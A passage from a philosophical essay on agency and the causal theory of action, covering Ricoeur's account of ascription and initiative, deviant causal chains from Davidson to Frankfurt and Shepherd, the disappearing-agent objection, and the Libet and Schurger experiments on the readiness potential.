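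It is also difficult to say what kind of statement an ascription is. Hart had compared "she did it" to a verdict. Ricoeur agrees that an ascription does more than report what happened, but he doesn't think it is a moral or legal judgement. If the treasurer put the chairs away after rehearsal, we can ascribe that to her too, and nobody will want to accuse or excuse her. Nal (2018), in *Ce que l’action doit à l’affection*, quotes him as saying that we have to be able to see agents as the owners and authors of their actions before we can judge them morally. Lelièvre (2024), in *Introduction to “Discourse, Metaphysics, and Hermeneutics of the Self” by Paul Ricoeur*, notes that Ricoeur later distinguished premoral forms of imputation from moral imputation.

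Ricoeur found some evidence for this order in Greek literature. A hero may say that a god robbed him of his reason and that he acted against his will, yet still call himself *aition*, the cause or the one responsible, because he doesn't separate the deed from himself. So a person can treat an act as his own even when he has what we would consider an excellent excuse.

Ascription may still be a kind of description. Geach's detective could wonder what would follow if Smith had hit the woman, without ascribing the blow to anyone. This suggests that authorship is a relation we can describe correctly or incorrectly. When the treasurer stands up and says "I wrote it", she does something nobody else can do for her, but her statement is true for the same reason as the secretary's "She wrote it". Ricoeur's point may be that no description of the letter, the pen and the movements of a hand will by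 itself include this relation.

The last difficulty is that we can finish answering "who?" but may never finish answering "why?" If the choir asks who wrote the letter, "the treasurer" ends the investigation. Her reasons for writing it are harder to trace. She envied the conductor because he got the job her friend wanted, which mattered to her because she had so few friends, and so on back into her childhood and into motives she can't see. Ricoeur, who had written a book about Freud, thought that no analysis exhausts such motives.

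One might doubt both halves of this claim. Anscombe thought that a series of "Why?" questions about someone's reasons does come to an end, for example when the person says she does something because it's pleasant. But the history of how someone came to have her reasons has no obvious end. And the search for an author doesn't always end cleanly, because the treasurer may have written what the committee told her to write.

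An investigation into *who* did something naturally stops at a person, since only a person counts as an answer. If we ask which tree fell on the car, we stop at a tree, but we don't conclude that the tree began anything.

### From Kant's antinomy to initiative

Ricoeur thinks the stopping point brings back Kant's third antinomy, and he doesn't treat it as a proof. The search for motives resembles the endless series of causes, and the search for an author resembles the demand for a beginning. Kant illustrates the idea that something can begin in the middle of the world's history with the example of a man getting up from his chair. Ricoeur wants to keep this idea without putting the beginning outside time.

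Ricoeur first separates the search for an action's author from the search for its causes, because if we treat the treasurer as one more link in the chain of causes, we lose the answer to "who?". But if the two stayed separate, she would be the author of something without ever having an effect on anything. So he then has to explain how an author and a chain of causes can be connected.

For this, Ricoeur uses von Wright's idea of setting a closed system in motion, as the cook does when she lights the gas ring under the kettle. Nal quotes the formula that to act is to make what an agent can do coincide with the initial stage of a closed physical system. Ricoeur thinks this needs the "I can" of Husserl and Merleau-Ponty, because the cook has to be able to do something without first working out which muscles to move. Petit makes the same connection by working backwards. If we ask how the cook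 lit the ring, and then how she turned the tap, we reach something she does directly with her body, in which the phenomenologist recognises the body's own power to act.

This power belongs to both sides of the antinomy because the body, as Husserl described it, is both a physical thing and what I act with. Ricoeur didn't think this makes the body transparent or obedient to its owner. Nal mentions two of his examples, the person who thinks "If only I can hold out!" and the one who tells his own trembling body that it would tremble more if it knew what was coming. In both, the body is partly oneself and partly a companion who may let one down.

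Ricoeur calls an act of this sort an *initiative*, which he defines as an intentional intervention in the course of the world's events by agents capable of reflection. He considers the power to take an initiative a basic fact, but he thinks we can see why we have to accept it only after working through the antinomy.

This is more complicated when other people are involved than it is with the kettle. When the treasurer posts her letter, its effects depend on what the committee decides, and a committee isn't a closed system. Nal reports that Ricoeur considered all action to be interaction, whether cooperation, competition or struggle, so that an agent can't fully foresee how others will respond. He also worried about how far an act extends. If the conductor resigns, the choir breaks up and a soprano moves to another city, it isn't clear how much of this the treasurer did. Von Wright's closed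 systems give us a place to stop in the case of the kettle, but we need another way to choose one when the consequences pass through other people's decisions.

### Confidence without proof

Ricoeur held that a person knows she has this power through *attestation*, her confidence that she can act and that it is she who acts. He thought this was more like believing in someone than believing that something is true. Unlike the certainty that Descartes claimed for "I think", attestation has no guarantee and is always open to suspicion. After studying Freud, Ricoeur had already replaced that certainty with what he called a wounded cogito, which, in the words Brennan quotes, "posits but does not possess itself".

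Ricoeur held that we know our powers only by using them. Suppose a man who has stopped drinking says, on his way to a wedding, "I can refuse." He can't prove this by introspection. His sister suspects that he is deceiving himself, and sometimes he does too. He can answer the suspicion by refusing the champagne, but it may return before the next wedding. Ricoeur compared this to testimony in court, where the only remedy for a false witness is a more credible one.

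The comparison is a little misleading, because the man is testifying about himself, from a position nobody else can occupy. Still, if his sister has watched him refuse at ten weddings, she has some evidence of her own. She *can* go on suspecting him, but it isn't very reasonable. The man's confidence also has an advantage over a witness's, because it may help to make itself true, just as the doubts of Young's woman with the heavy box helped to keep the box on the floor. However, his confidence, like the pianist's sense of what she can do, isn't evidence about whether earlier causes determined what he did.

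### Whether there is an experience of acting

Ricoeur wanted phenomenology and the analysis of language to support each other, but English-speaking philosophers showed little interest. Petit thinks this was partly because of the place Ricoeur gave to experience. Ricoeur put phenomenological analyses underneath linguistic ones, holding that experience is the foundation for what we say about action, which in turn expresses that experience. Followers of Wittgenstein saw this as an appeal to something nobody else could check, and thought the shared use of a language was foundation enough. Ricoeur replied that sense begins before words, in a body that can move in some ways but not others. For example, a pianist may feel that a chord is within her reach without being able to say how far apart her fingers are.

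A more radical objection, which Petit associates with Wittgenstein and Vincent Descombes, is that phenomenology has no special experience of acting to describe. In 1950 Ricoeur wrote that he understood himself first of all as the one who says "I will". The objectors think this involves two mistakes about grammar. The first is to class willing with seeing as forms of thinking, in Descartes's very broad sense, even though opening a door changes it and seeing it doesn't. The second is to treat "I" as the name of a thing, "the subject", when it only indicates who is speaking.

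Petit replies that a phenomenologist has as much right as anyone to mean what he says. People live through their voluntary actions, and this experience has a structure that we can bring out by comparing examples. He finds it close to irrational to deny that lived experience exists.

Descombes replies that we have all sorts of experiences when we act, but that intending doesn't consist in any of them. Someone who plans to go to Italy may feel excited or anxious about it, but neither feeling makes it true that he intends to go. So "intend" isn't a verb of experience like "see" or "hear". Descombes also sees a danger in Ricoeur's early claim that to act is to think. Descartes held that I can't know from consciousness whether I am really walking, only that I seem to be. A phenomenology that described only how walking seems would therefore leave out the actual walking.

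Descombes gets the better of this exchange, since Petit mostly defends something Descombes didn't attack. But the objection harms Ricoeur's position less than Petit's. Descombes points out that Ricoeur's descriptions of willing rely more on the grammar of sentences like "I want to travel" than on how anything feels. He also thinks that agents are real, even though the philosopher's "self" is a fiction. On his view, people write books and build houses because they have causal powers to bring about changes intentionally, knowing that they are carrying out their own plans. This is very close to what Ricoeur called initiative. Ricoeur could grant that the pianist's feeling about the chord isn't her ability to play it. He needs only her confidence in that ability, which she could have without any particular feeling.

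### Whether "initiative" explains anything

Davidson would probably have said that "initiative" only names the problem. An initiative is an intentional intervention, and to intervene is already to do something. If we say that the treasurer's letter was her initiative, we seem to say that she wrote it intentionally and that it made a difference, which we already knew. Davidson made the same complaint about agent causality.

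Ricoeur has an answer, because he didn't offer initiative as an analysis of action. He argued, much as Strawson had argued about persons, that we can't do without it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We ask both who did something and why, and an answer to one of these questions doesn't replace an answer to the other.
2. What a person does has effects in the same world in which her motives and their causes are found.
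3. So something must belong both to the person, as her own, and to the course of the world.
4. Her power to act with her body does.

This seems a good reason to think that we need the idea of such a power to describe ourselves as acting. But Davidson could accept it and ask what the power consists in. He could also say that the treasurer's intention belongs both to her and to the course of the world. And a neurologist could widen the system to include the treasurer as well as the letter, and look for whatever made her start writing. Ricoeur can rightly say that the choir would still be correct to answer "the treasurer" when someone asks who did it, but this would also be true on Davidson's theory.

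In *Discourse, Metaphysics, and Hermeneutics of the Self*, a lecture he gave in 1993, Ricoeur (2024) tried to go further by connecting human action with Aristotle's distinction between what something can be and what it actually is. He called this a wager. It places the treasurer's power in a broader class of powers that also includes an acorn's power to become an oak, so Ricoeur faces the same problem as Alvarez and Hyman did with their acid.

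The idea of initiative is more useful as a reminder of what a theory of action has to cover. If we mentioned only the treasurer's envy and the movement of her pen, we would leave out that she planned the letter as something she herself would do, relied on being able to write it, and could later own up to it. Ricoeur was right to insist on all three, but he didn't show that causes can't account for them.

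## Does a causal account leave the agent out?

To account for what Ricoeur thought was missing, causes must produce the action in the right way. Davidson's 1973 example of a climber shows how they can fail to do so. The climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack and the man falls. The climber had a reason to let go, and having that reason caused his hands to open, but he didn't choose to let go or do it intentionally.

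Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Chisholm had described another in 1966. A man plans to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. The plan agitates him so much that he drives far too fast and runs over a pedestrian who, though he doesn't know it, is his uncle. His desire for his uncle's death caused him to kill his uncle, but he did so by accident.

The climber's case goes wrong before there is any action, because his hands just open. The nephew is acting, since he is driving on purpose, and things go wrong between his driving and the death. By the criterion in Davidson's "Agency", the nephew killed his uncle, though not intentionally, whereas letting go of the rope wasn't something the climber did. So the nephew's case is about which actions are intentional, while the climber's raises Wittgenstein's question about what makes a movement an action.

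Davidson took a simpler example of the nephew's problem from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that a killing is intentional only if the death comes about roughly as the killer had reasoned it would. This excludes the pigs and the car accident. Some cases remain unclear, such as a bullet that glances off a gatepost and still hits the victim, but perhaps the word "intentionally" is equally unclear there. Armstrong's suggestion doesn't help with the climber. If he had made a plan, it would have been to loosen his hold so that the man fell and the weight was gone, and that is what happened. The trouble came earlier, before he loosened his hold.

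### Repairing the climber's chain

Davidson considered adding that the belief and the want must first cause the climber to *want* to loosen his hold. But this new want could unnerve him too, and so could an intention. For example, he might decide to let go as soon as the other man looks away, and be so horrified by this decision that his hands go slack at once.

Alfred Mele proposes that an intention to act now must be the immediate cause of what follows. In both versions of the climber's story, nervousness comes in between, so the proposal gives the right answer. One might object that other events, such as signals in the spinal cord, always come between an intention and the movement of a hand. Mele can reply that the intention only has to be the immediate cause of the action's first stage, which takes place in the brain. But we can then imagine a climber whose intention to let go is the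 immediate cause of a spasm, without any panic, and a spasm still isn't an action.

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop looked at how closely the movement depends on what the agent intends. Someone who opens her hands on purpose would have opened only the left one, or opened both more slowly, if she had intended to. The climber's hands would have gone slack in the same way whichever of these he had intended. Requiring this dependence excludes the spasm as well as the panic.

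Brewer similarly says that the climber's reasons make sense of his letting go, but that the fact that they make sense of it is causally irrelevant to his letting go. The content of his thought did matter, since a thought about lunch wouldn't have unnerved him. But the thought of dropping his companion might have unnerved him just as much if he hadn't wanted to drop him.

Cases involving a second person are harder to judge. Suppose a neuroscientist reads a patient's intentions on a scanner and makes her arm do exactly what she intends, so that the movement varies perfectly with the content of her intention. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby says of a case like this that the scientist raised the arm, if anyone did. Peacocke excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions. Bishop thought this was too strict, because a helper might only be doing the work of a damaged nerve.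 He required instead that any feedback about the movement's progress return to the agent and not to somebody else. This seems an improvement, but it shifts attention from what started the movement to who is monitoring it.

Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that causal theorists pay too much attention to what happens before a movement and too little to what happens during it. On his view, behaviour is purposive if something adjusts its course to make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and it is action if the agent guides it. The widening of a person's pupils as the light fades is purposive, but it isn't action because she doesn't guide it.

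An agent can guide a movement without interfering with it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but he is ready to brake or steer if he needs to. Frankfurt thinks the driver is guiding the car, even though he isn't causing it to move.

Frankfurt's spider example supports the same idea. A spider can move its own legs, or a boy can make them move in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. So the contrast between what a creature does and what happens to it exists for spiders too, and Frankfurt concluded that it can't depend on intentions or on reasons of Davidson's kind. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions this argument's assumption that spiders have no intentions, citing research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach prey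 they can no longer see, which at least looks like planning. But the example would probably work as well with a simpler animal.

Frankfurt's account also gives the right answer about the climber. If something had pressed his fingers closed again, he wouldn't have reopened them. The account also handles a variation that the other repairs weren't designed for. Suppose his grip slips slowly, and he notices, could easily tighten it, and doesn't bother. He is rather like the coasting driver, and we would probably say that he let the man fall on purpose, although panic started the slipping.

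The weak point in Frankfurt's account is the phrase "the agent is guiding it". Something in the person's body adjusts her pupils, and Frankfurt has to say why this doesn't count as her adjusting them, which looks like the original question again. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, tries to answer it by using psychological research to explain what guidance by the individual is. A causalist can also say that a person guides a movement when her intention keeps correcting it, or would correct it if it went astray. On this view, the coasting driver is guiding the car because his intention to get safely down the hill would make him steer if the car drifted. If this is right, guidance improves the causal theory rather than replacing it.

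Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's later view of action is incompatible with the point of his famous 1969 example. In the example, a man does something on his own, but a hidden controller would have made him do it if he had shown any sign of not doing it. The man seems responsible although he couldn't have done otherwise. But if the controller had stepped in, the controller would have guided the movement. On Frankfurt's later view, the movement then wouldn't have been the man's action, so the man did have an alternative.

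Joshua Shepherd brings many of these ideas together in *The Shape of Agency* (2021). Roughly, he thinks that a person has control over something to the extent that she can make it match her plan repeatedly and in varied circumstances. A particular success isn't deviant if the way it came about would also have produced success in a suitable range of other circumstances. The climber's panic did what he wanted only once, by luck. If he had wanted to lower the man gently, the same panic would have made him drop the man instead.

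We have to decide which circumstances belong in the range. An exhausted climber who lets go on purpose may have very little control left, so we can't require much. But if we choose the range by asking in which cases the person was really acting, we haven't explained what acting is.

We could invent a further case in which a climber's panic always gives him exactly the movement he intends, whatever it is, and corrects the movement if something disturbs it. But this is no longer obviously a counterexample, because panic that works like that seems to be just a strange part of the system by which he moves his hands. This is a reason to think the repairs based on sensitivity and guidance are on the right track, even if nobody has stated them perfectly.

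### Why Davidson gave up

Davidson didn't think a better formula would help. He argued that a complete causal analysis of intentional action would give a law of behaviour, since it would list conditions under which people always act. Paul Churchland had proposed such a law, according to which a person performs an action if she wants something, believes the action is the best way to get it, has no overriding want, and both knows how to perform it and is able to. Davidson objected that she may never put the want and the belief together, just as someone may believe the premises of an argument without drawing the conclusion. He also thought we may have no way to tell which want is overriding except by seeing which one she acts on.

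Davidson thought that if we patch the law with more psychological words of this kind, the law will start to look true by definition. To turn it into a serious law, we would have to state its conditions in physical or behavioural terms, and he had argued elsewhere that no strict laws connect such conditions with reasons. So we have to go on saying that reasons "cause" actions without saying exactly how. He admitted that this use of "cause" is "a cloak for ignorance".

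This argument seems to require too much of a repair. Bishop and Shepherd start with a movement that the person's attitudes have already caused, and ask what else has to be true for it to be an intentional action. They aren't trying to predict what people will do from their reasons. An answer could be informative even though it mentions causes and wouldn't tell us in advance whether anyone will act.

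Davidson also thought his theory could survive without the repair. We can know that the poisoner acted out of mercy, and that this motive caused his act, without being able to define the right kind of causing. *On deviant causal chains* likewise denies that we need a general criterion. Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, explains how this could be so. Even if no definition in terms of events captures what it is for an agent to act, each particular action might consist entirely of events causing other events. Corkscrews come in so many designs that nobody could define them by the arrangement of their parts, but a particular corkscrew is nothing more than its parts and how they fit together.

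Hornsby also does without a full analysis, but she thinks the failure to find one shows that something was missing from the start. On her account, someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it, in trying she exercises her capacity to raise it, and the arm rises because she tries. The climber fails this test because he exercises no capacity to let go. Hornsby accepts that the account is circular but thinks it can still be instructive.

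### Whether events can add up to a doing

Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, attacks what she calls the "standard story", on which actions are bodily movements that an agent's desires and beliefs cause and make sense of. She complains that in this story nobody does anything. Like Alvarez and Hyman, she distinguishes a driver's moving her foot from the foot's moving, and thinks that only the first is an action. Unlike them, she accepts that actions are events, but she thinks we can recognise an event as an action only if we already think of a person as having brought something about.

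Hornsby also argues that people do some things intentionally without there being any event of their doing them. Someone who doesn't want to talk may let the telephone ring. Or suppose an actress spoils a show because she wants revenge on her producer. She might do it by putting a sleeping tablet in the leading man's drink, or by not turning up. Her wanting revenge seems to give the same kind of explanation in both cases. But if she stays away, no movement of hers is her spoiling the show.

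Davidson counts standing still as a bodily movement, which may cover the case of the telephone but not that of the actress, who could have spent the evening dancing. However, as Hornsby (1999) shows in *Anomalousness in Action*, a causalist doesn't have to claim that every explanation of what somebody did explains an event. Mary and Jane both fail to answer a question that they think is stupid, and both would like stupid questions to go unanswered. Mary keeps quiet for this reason, whereas Jane keeps quiet because she never joins in a discussion when Jack is present. So only Mary's opinion of the question made a difference. Hornsby thinks this difference is causal, even though neither woman's silence is an event. She therefore accepts Davidson's claim that giving someone's reasons is a kind of causal explanation, and rejects only his further claim that reasons are causes.

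Hornsby's most general argument begins with Hume, who learned from anatomy that when we move a limb, the will acts first on muscles, nerves and "animal spirits". He inferred that we have no power to move our limbs, only the power to move these spirits, which we know nothing about. She thinks that looking for agency in a series of events leads to absurd conclusions like this one. Thomas Nagel had similarly described the feeling that nothing is left for us to do if we see our actions as part of the flow of events in nature.

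But Hume's conclusion doesn't follow from the anatomy he cites. If moving the spirits makes the arm rise, then a person who can move them can raise her arm, as Davidson argued about moving a finger. The feeling that Nagel describes doesn't show that a causal account leaves anything out, either. If someone listed everything that each member of a choir sang and then complained that the list omitted the choir's singing, we would say that the list already included it. Markus Schlosser similarly argues that the standard theory explains what the agent's role consists in rather than removing her.

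Causalists can also go on talking about people in the ordinary way. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom quotes Mele's remark that Sam, not Sam's intentions and skills, sinks free throws. Pereboom accepts this way of speaking but thinks a causalist still has to say that only events make such statements true.

The comparison with a choir isn't perfect. Singers do things, so we can easily see how their singing could amount to the choir's, but a neuron firing isn't a small act. Hornsby would add that if we say a person's wanting something caused *her moving her arm*, we have already said that she did something, so the wanting can't be what makes it an action. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats that sentence as a definition of action, but it doesn't show that her moving her arm involves anything besides events.

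### Acts in which the agent takes no part

David Velleman's complaint in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) differs from Hornsby's, though he too writes that in the standard story no person does anything. As Clarke notes, Velleman concedes that the story gives sufficient conditions for action. He thinks it leaves out only what he calls "full-blooded" action.

In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand comments provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his remarks so hurtful. His desires caused the resolution, and the resolution caused him to say things that carried it out. But he might well feel that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

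Anscombe would say that the man spoke sharply on purpose but didn't end the friendship intentionally, because if someone had asked him during the meeting why he was ending it, he would have said that he wasn't aware of doing so. This explains much of the example, but it doesn't cover the addict who knows exactly what he is doing when he injects heroin and wishes he could resist.

Velleman answers by adding a cause that played no part in the quarrel, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He thinks that when a person deliberates, this desire adds its force to whichever motives seem to provide the best reasons. It does what we think of the agent as doing, so when it helps to cause an action, we can say that the agent caused it.

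Why should this desire stand for the person any more than resentment does? A man could see his need for a reason for everything as a nervous habit he picked up from his father. Velleman can reply that if the man then asks whether he should resist the habit, he is looking for a reason, so the desire still motivates him. That seems true, but it shows only that he can't deliberate without the desire, not that the desire is him.

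Michael Bratman looks for the agent's point of view in her policies about her own desires. The man in the quarrel might have a policy of giving no weight to old grudges in deciding how to treat people. If he spoke out of a grudge, he acted against a policy that helps keep his plans and his life coherent over time. Bratman thinks such policies represent the person's point of view better than a passing desire can.

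Hornsby objects that hardly anyone seems to have policies of this kind. If a considerate person has a policy at all, it is probably just to be considerate. She also thinks that we don't govern ourselves only when a policy is operating, since much of what a self-governing person does in a day is unremarkable. Bratman could reply that people follow policies they would never put into words. But Hornsby still seems right about ordinary actions, since no special state seems to be needed for someone to take part when she gets up to make tea.

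Schlosser suggests that a person's desires and intentions are her own by default, unless something alienates her from them, so we don't need an extra state to represent her. On this view, we only need to explain what goes wrong in cases like the quarrel or the addiction, and the explanation may differ from case to case. This seems more plausible than Velleman's or Bratman's account as a theory of ordinary action, though it leaves open what alienation is.

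### Evenly balanced reasons

Pereboom's complaint is about decisions between options that the agent has equally strong reasons to choose. He discusses Mark Balaguer's example of Ralph, who is deciding whether to leave Mayberry for New York. Ralph would like to play for the Giants and star on Broadway, but he would also like to marry Robbi Anna and manage the local hot-dog restaurant. His motives for going and for staying are equally strong, so they make each decision equally likely. He just decides to go.

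Pereboom's argument runs as follows:

1. The events that might have caused Ralph's decision made it no more likely that he would go than that he would stay.
2. So these events don't settle which decision he makes.
3. If only events are causes, nothing else could settle it.
4. So Ralph doesn't settle it, and he lacks the control he would need to be morally responsible for it.

Pereboom holds that to settle a matter is to determine what happens and to make the difference to it, an account he takes partly from Steward. He aims the argument mainly at people who think that only events are causes and that a free decision can't have causes that guarantee it. He thinks the argument applies to their view even when the motives are unequal, because on that view the stronger motives still don't guarantee the decision.

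Balaguer replies that however often we replayed the decision, Ralph would do the choosing each time, and that we couldn't want more control over a choice between equal options. Clarke replies that Ralph settles the matter *by deciding*. Nothing settled it beforehand, and once he has decided, nothing remains to be settled. Pereboom answers that settling is a way of exercising control, and that people who think only events are causes also take control to be a matter of what causes what. Ralph's deciding doesn't cause his decision, because it is his decision. Its possible causes are the desires and beliefs on each side, and those were evenly balanced.

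Much depends on whether Ralph can control his decision only by causing it. If deciding is itself an exercise of control, Clarke's reply is enough. If it isn't, we can ask why it would help for Ralph himself to be the cause. He might have caused the other decision instead, and as in Leo's case, nothing about him beforehand explains why he didn't. Pereboom says that an agent's control lies in her causing the decision, so she needn't also control whether she causes it. This is coherent, but it is not clear why someone couldn't likewise say that Ralph's control lies in his deciding.

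Pereboom doubts that anyone has an undetermined power of this kind. Suppose there are many possible actions and, according to physics, the bodily part of each has a probability of 0.32. If agents settled independently whether to perform these actions, it would be a wild coincidence if they performed about 32 per cent of them. He therefore takes seriously the idea that agents cause their actions but that earlier causes determine them to do so.

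Pereboom also uses ties against Velleman, because a desire to act on the best reasons can't settle a choice between equally good ones. But he admits that his argument is weaker against someone who thinks that our actions have determining causes, who can say that exact ties hardly ever happen and that people resolve them with something like a mental coin toss. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup because it was nearer hasn't disappeared as an agent. This is harder to say about Ralph, whose choice will change his whole life, but if his reasons really are equal, it is hard to see how he could decide better.

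### What a better causal theory could do

The climber example gives causalists a reason to improve their theory, and adding sensitivity and guidance does improve it. In his complaint, Velleman is also asking for a better causal theory, and he and Bratman both try to supply one. A causalist could answer Pereboom's complaint by accepting that our decisions have determining causes, or by agreeing with Clarke that we can control a decision without causing it. A causalist who rejects both options can't answer it just by adding more desires or policies, because these could be evenly balanced too.

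Hornsby's complaint is different, because she would reject any theory of this kind, however well it explained control. Anything added to the theory would be another event or state, and she thinks no collection of these could tell us what it is for a person to do something. Ricoeur's question "who?" leads him to a similar conclusion. They may be right that we can't define action without mentioning agents. But if Clarke is right, every action could still consist only of events. Hornsby would need a further argument about what exists to show that agents are something more than a causal theory allows.

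## What experiments on spontaneous movement show

Chisholm argued in 1964 that when a person acts, she directly causes an event in her own brain. A year later, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found brain activity that looked like the beginning of a voluntary movement. When people move at times of their own choosing, a slow change in electrical potential, called the readiness potential, builds up over the scalp for a second or more beforehand. It is hard to see in the recording of a single movement, so researchers usually line up dozens of recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

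### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after this build-up starts. Their results come from five college students, who watched a spot of light travel round a dial once every 2.56 seconds. After the first lap, the students flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The experimenters encouraged them to let the urge come by itself, without planning, and averaged their brain activity over series of forty movements.

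The students reported that their wish to move came, on average, about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In most of the series in which every movement had felt spontaneous, the readiness potential started about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, or about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. In series that included some planning, it started about a second before muscle activity. In five series it started late, less than 100 milliseconds before the wish by one measure of its onset.

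People find it hard to judge where a moving spot was when they noticed something, so the students also timed faint pulses to the skin of the hand. They placed these about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this error puts the wish about 150 milliseconds before the muscle activates, and so even longer after the start of the readiness potential. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* lists four later studies by independent groups that reproduced and extended the result.

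Haggard and Libet state the inference that made the experiment famous. If the conscious intention comes before the brain's preparation for the movement, it could start that preparation. If it comes afterward, it must be a consequence of brain activity, not its cause, so there is no conscious free will.

But an event can be a consequence of one thing and the cause of another, like a domino in the middle of a row. The students' wishes came early enough to have caused their movements, even if something in the brain had caused the wishes. So the experiment counts against the claim that a conscious choice is the *first* event leading to a movement, but not against the claim that conscious choices cause movements. Someone might hold the first claim if she wanted conscious choices to be spontaneous in Kant's strict sense. In *Volitional Control of Movement*, Hallett (2007) argues for the stronger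 conclusion that free will isn't a driving force for movement but only an awareness of what kind of movement it is. To show this, we would need evidence that the movement would have happened in the same way without the wish, which the order of events can't provide.

Three of the students also said that a few of their movements had surprised them, because they hadn't noticed any urge beforehand. This finding is harder to reconcile with the view that a voluntary movement needs a conscious wish. The movements could still have been intentional by Anscombe's test, because the students, if asked why they had moved, could have answered that they were taking part in an experiment.

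Libet believed that consciousness still had some control. The students sometimes felt an urge to move and let it pass, so he and his colleagues suggested that a person can consciously veto a movement the brain has already begun to prepare. But the veto might also be prepared unconsciously. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, let people choose whether to press a key at once or hold back briefly, and found that brain activity before the signal to respond predicted which they would do. This makes the veto no more a first cause than the urge was, but again it doesn't show that the veto has no effect.

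### Noise and a threshold

All of this assumes that the readiness potential is the brain getting ready to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that it may be mostly a by-product of random fluctuations and of how researchers average them. Their model works like this:

1. The participant knows that she is supposed to move at some point soon. This raises the activity in the brain's movement system to a level somewhat below the threshold at which a movement starts.
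2. The activity fluctuates at random around this level. It changes gradually, so if it is high now, it will probably still be fairly high a moment later.
3. Sooner or later a fluctuation takes the activity over the threshold. Schurger and his colleagues call this the "neural decision to move now", and the movement follows about 150 milliseconds later.

In a model of this type, the activity *x* changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

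(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant push towards moving, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is a new random number at each step, and *c* sets the size of the noise. Without the noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, and if that is below the threshold, the participant would never move.

Random fluctuations can produce a smooth build-up when recordings of them are averaged. Suppose you averaged a river's water levels over the ten days before each of its floods. The average would climb steadily towards the flood, because water levels change gradually and because you had left out all the times when the river rose and then fell again. But nothing at the start of the climb decided that there would be a flood. Researchers select their data in the same way when they average only the recordings that end in a movement.

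Schurger and his colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people, two of whom showed no identifiable readiness potential. They chose the model's settings to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96), which is impressive because they hadn't adjusted it to do so.

They also tested a new prediction. In a second version of the task, clicks sometimes interrupted the participants, who had to press the button as fast as they could. If activity drifts up and down all the time, a click will sometimes come when it is near the threshold, and the response should then be quick. The fastest third of responses did follow a more negative voltage than the slowest third, and the difference was already there in the half second before the click. The participants couldn't have been preparing for a click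 they couldn't predict. The researchers also told them to say "coincidence" if it came just as they were about to move, and left out these trials, about 4 per cent of the total.

In 1983, Libet and his colleagues considered a model with random fluctuations and a threshold. They argued that a consistent bias towards moving would still have to begin when the readiness potential did. The river example shows that this doesn't follow, because selecting records is enough to produce the climb.

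On Schurger's model, awareness may not be late. His participants reported the urge about 150 milliseconds before they pressed the button, which is about when activity crosses the threshold in the model. But the model doesn't show whether the urge has any effect, and a conscious choice still wouldn't be the first cause, because earlier fluctuations help bring the activity to the threshold. Schurger and his colleagues also say they have shown only that the readiness potential *could* arise in this way. Brain activity varies less from trial to trial as a self-initiated movement approaches, which is some evidence of more consistent preparation, and the model can reproduce this only if the noise itself decreases.

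Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, conclude that the early readiness potential doesn't reflect awareness of motor preparation. This counts against dating the conscious intention to the start of the build-up, on the suspicion that people are already dimly aware of preparing to move and that Libet's clock missed it. Libet and Schurger could both have expected this result.

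### Does an earlier brain event exclude the agent?

Suppose that Schurger is wrong and the brain does start preparing a movement half a second before the person is aware of wanting to make it. This could refute agent causation only if the preparation left nothing for the agent to cause. We don't know that the preparation guarantees the movement, because the averages leave out any preparation that wasn't followed by one. *Free will beyond confusion* stresses that even on Libet's own view, the readiness potential represents only the initiation of a movement, which doesn't have to lead to its execution. O'Connor thinks earlier events change the probability that an agent will form an intention, and he could count the readiness potential among them. Even a guarantee wouldn't undermine Alvarez and Hyman's view, since they think that a person and an event in her nervous system can both cause her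 arm to rise.

Chisholm's view is the most vulnerable to these experiments, because he thinks that no other event causes the event that begins an action. He could say that the agent causes a later event, such as the crossing of the threshold. But this seems compatible with any possible recording, so the experiments can't refute or support it.

The noise in Schurger's model doesn't help agent causalists. A fluctuation counts as "random" because the model doesn't predict it, but earlier physical events may still determine it. And if nothing did, a movement that started when chance pushed some activity over a threshold would be very like the unguided beginning rejected in Kant's antithesis.

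Events in the brain come before the movement and probably help to cause it, but this doesn't establish Davidson's view. He claimed that the agent's *reasons* cause the movement, and nobody has identified the readiness potential with a desire or a belief. A student in Libet's laboratory flexed his wrist because he wanted to do what the experimenter had asked. He had that reason throughout the session, so it explains why he flexed his wrist but not why he did so at one moment rather than half a second later. Davidson can accept this, because a primary reason doesn't have to single out one particular movement. *The performance of mind* makes the related point that the students had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late.

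To support Davidson, an experiment would have to vary people's reasons and find that this changed what led to the movement.

### Choosing a moment and choosing a charity

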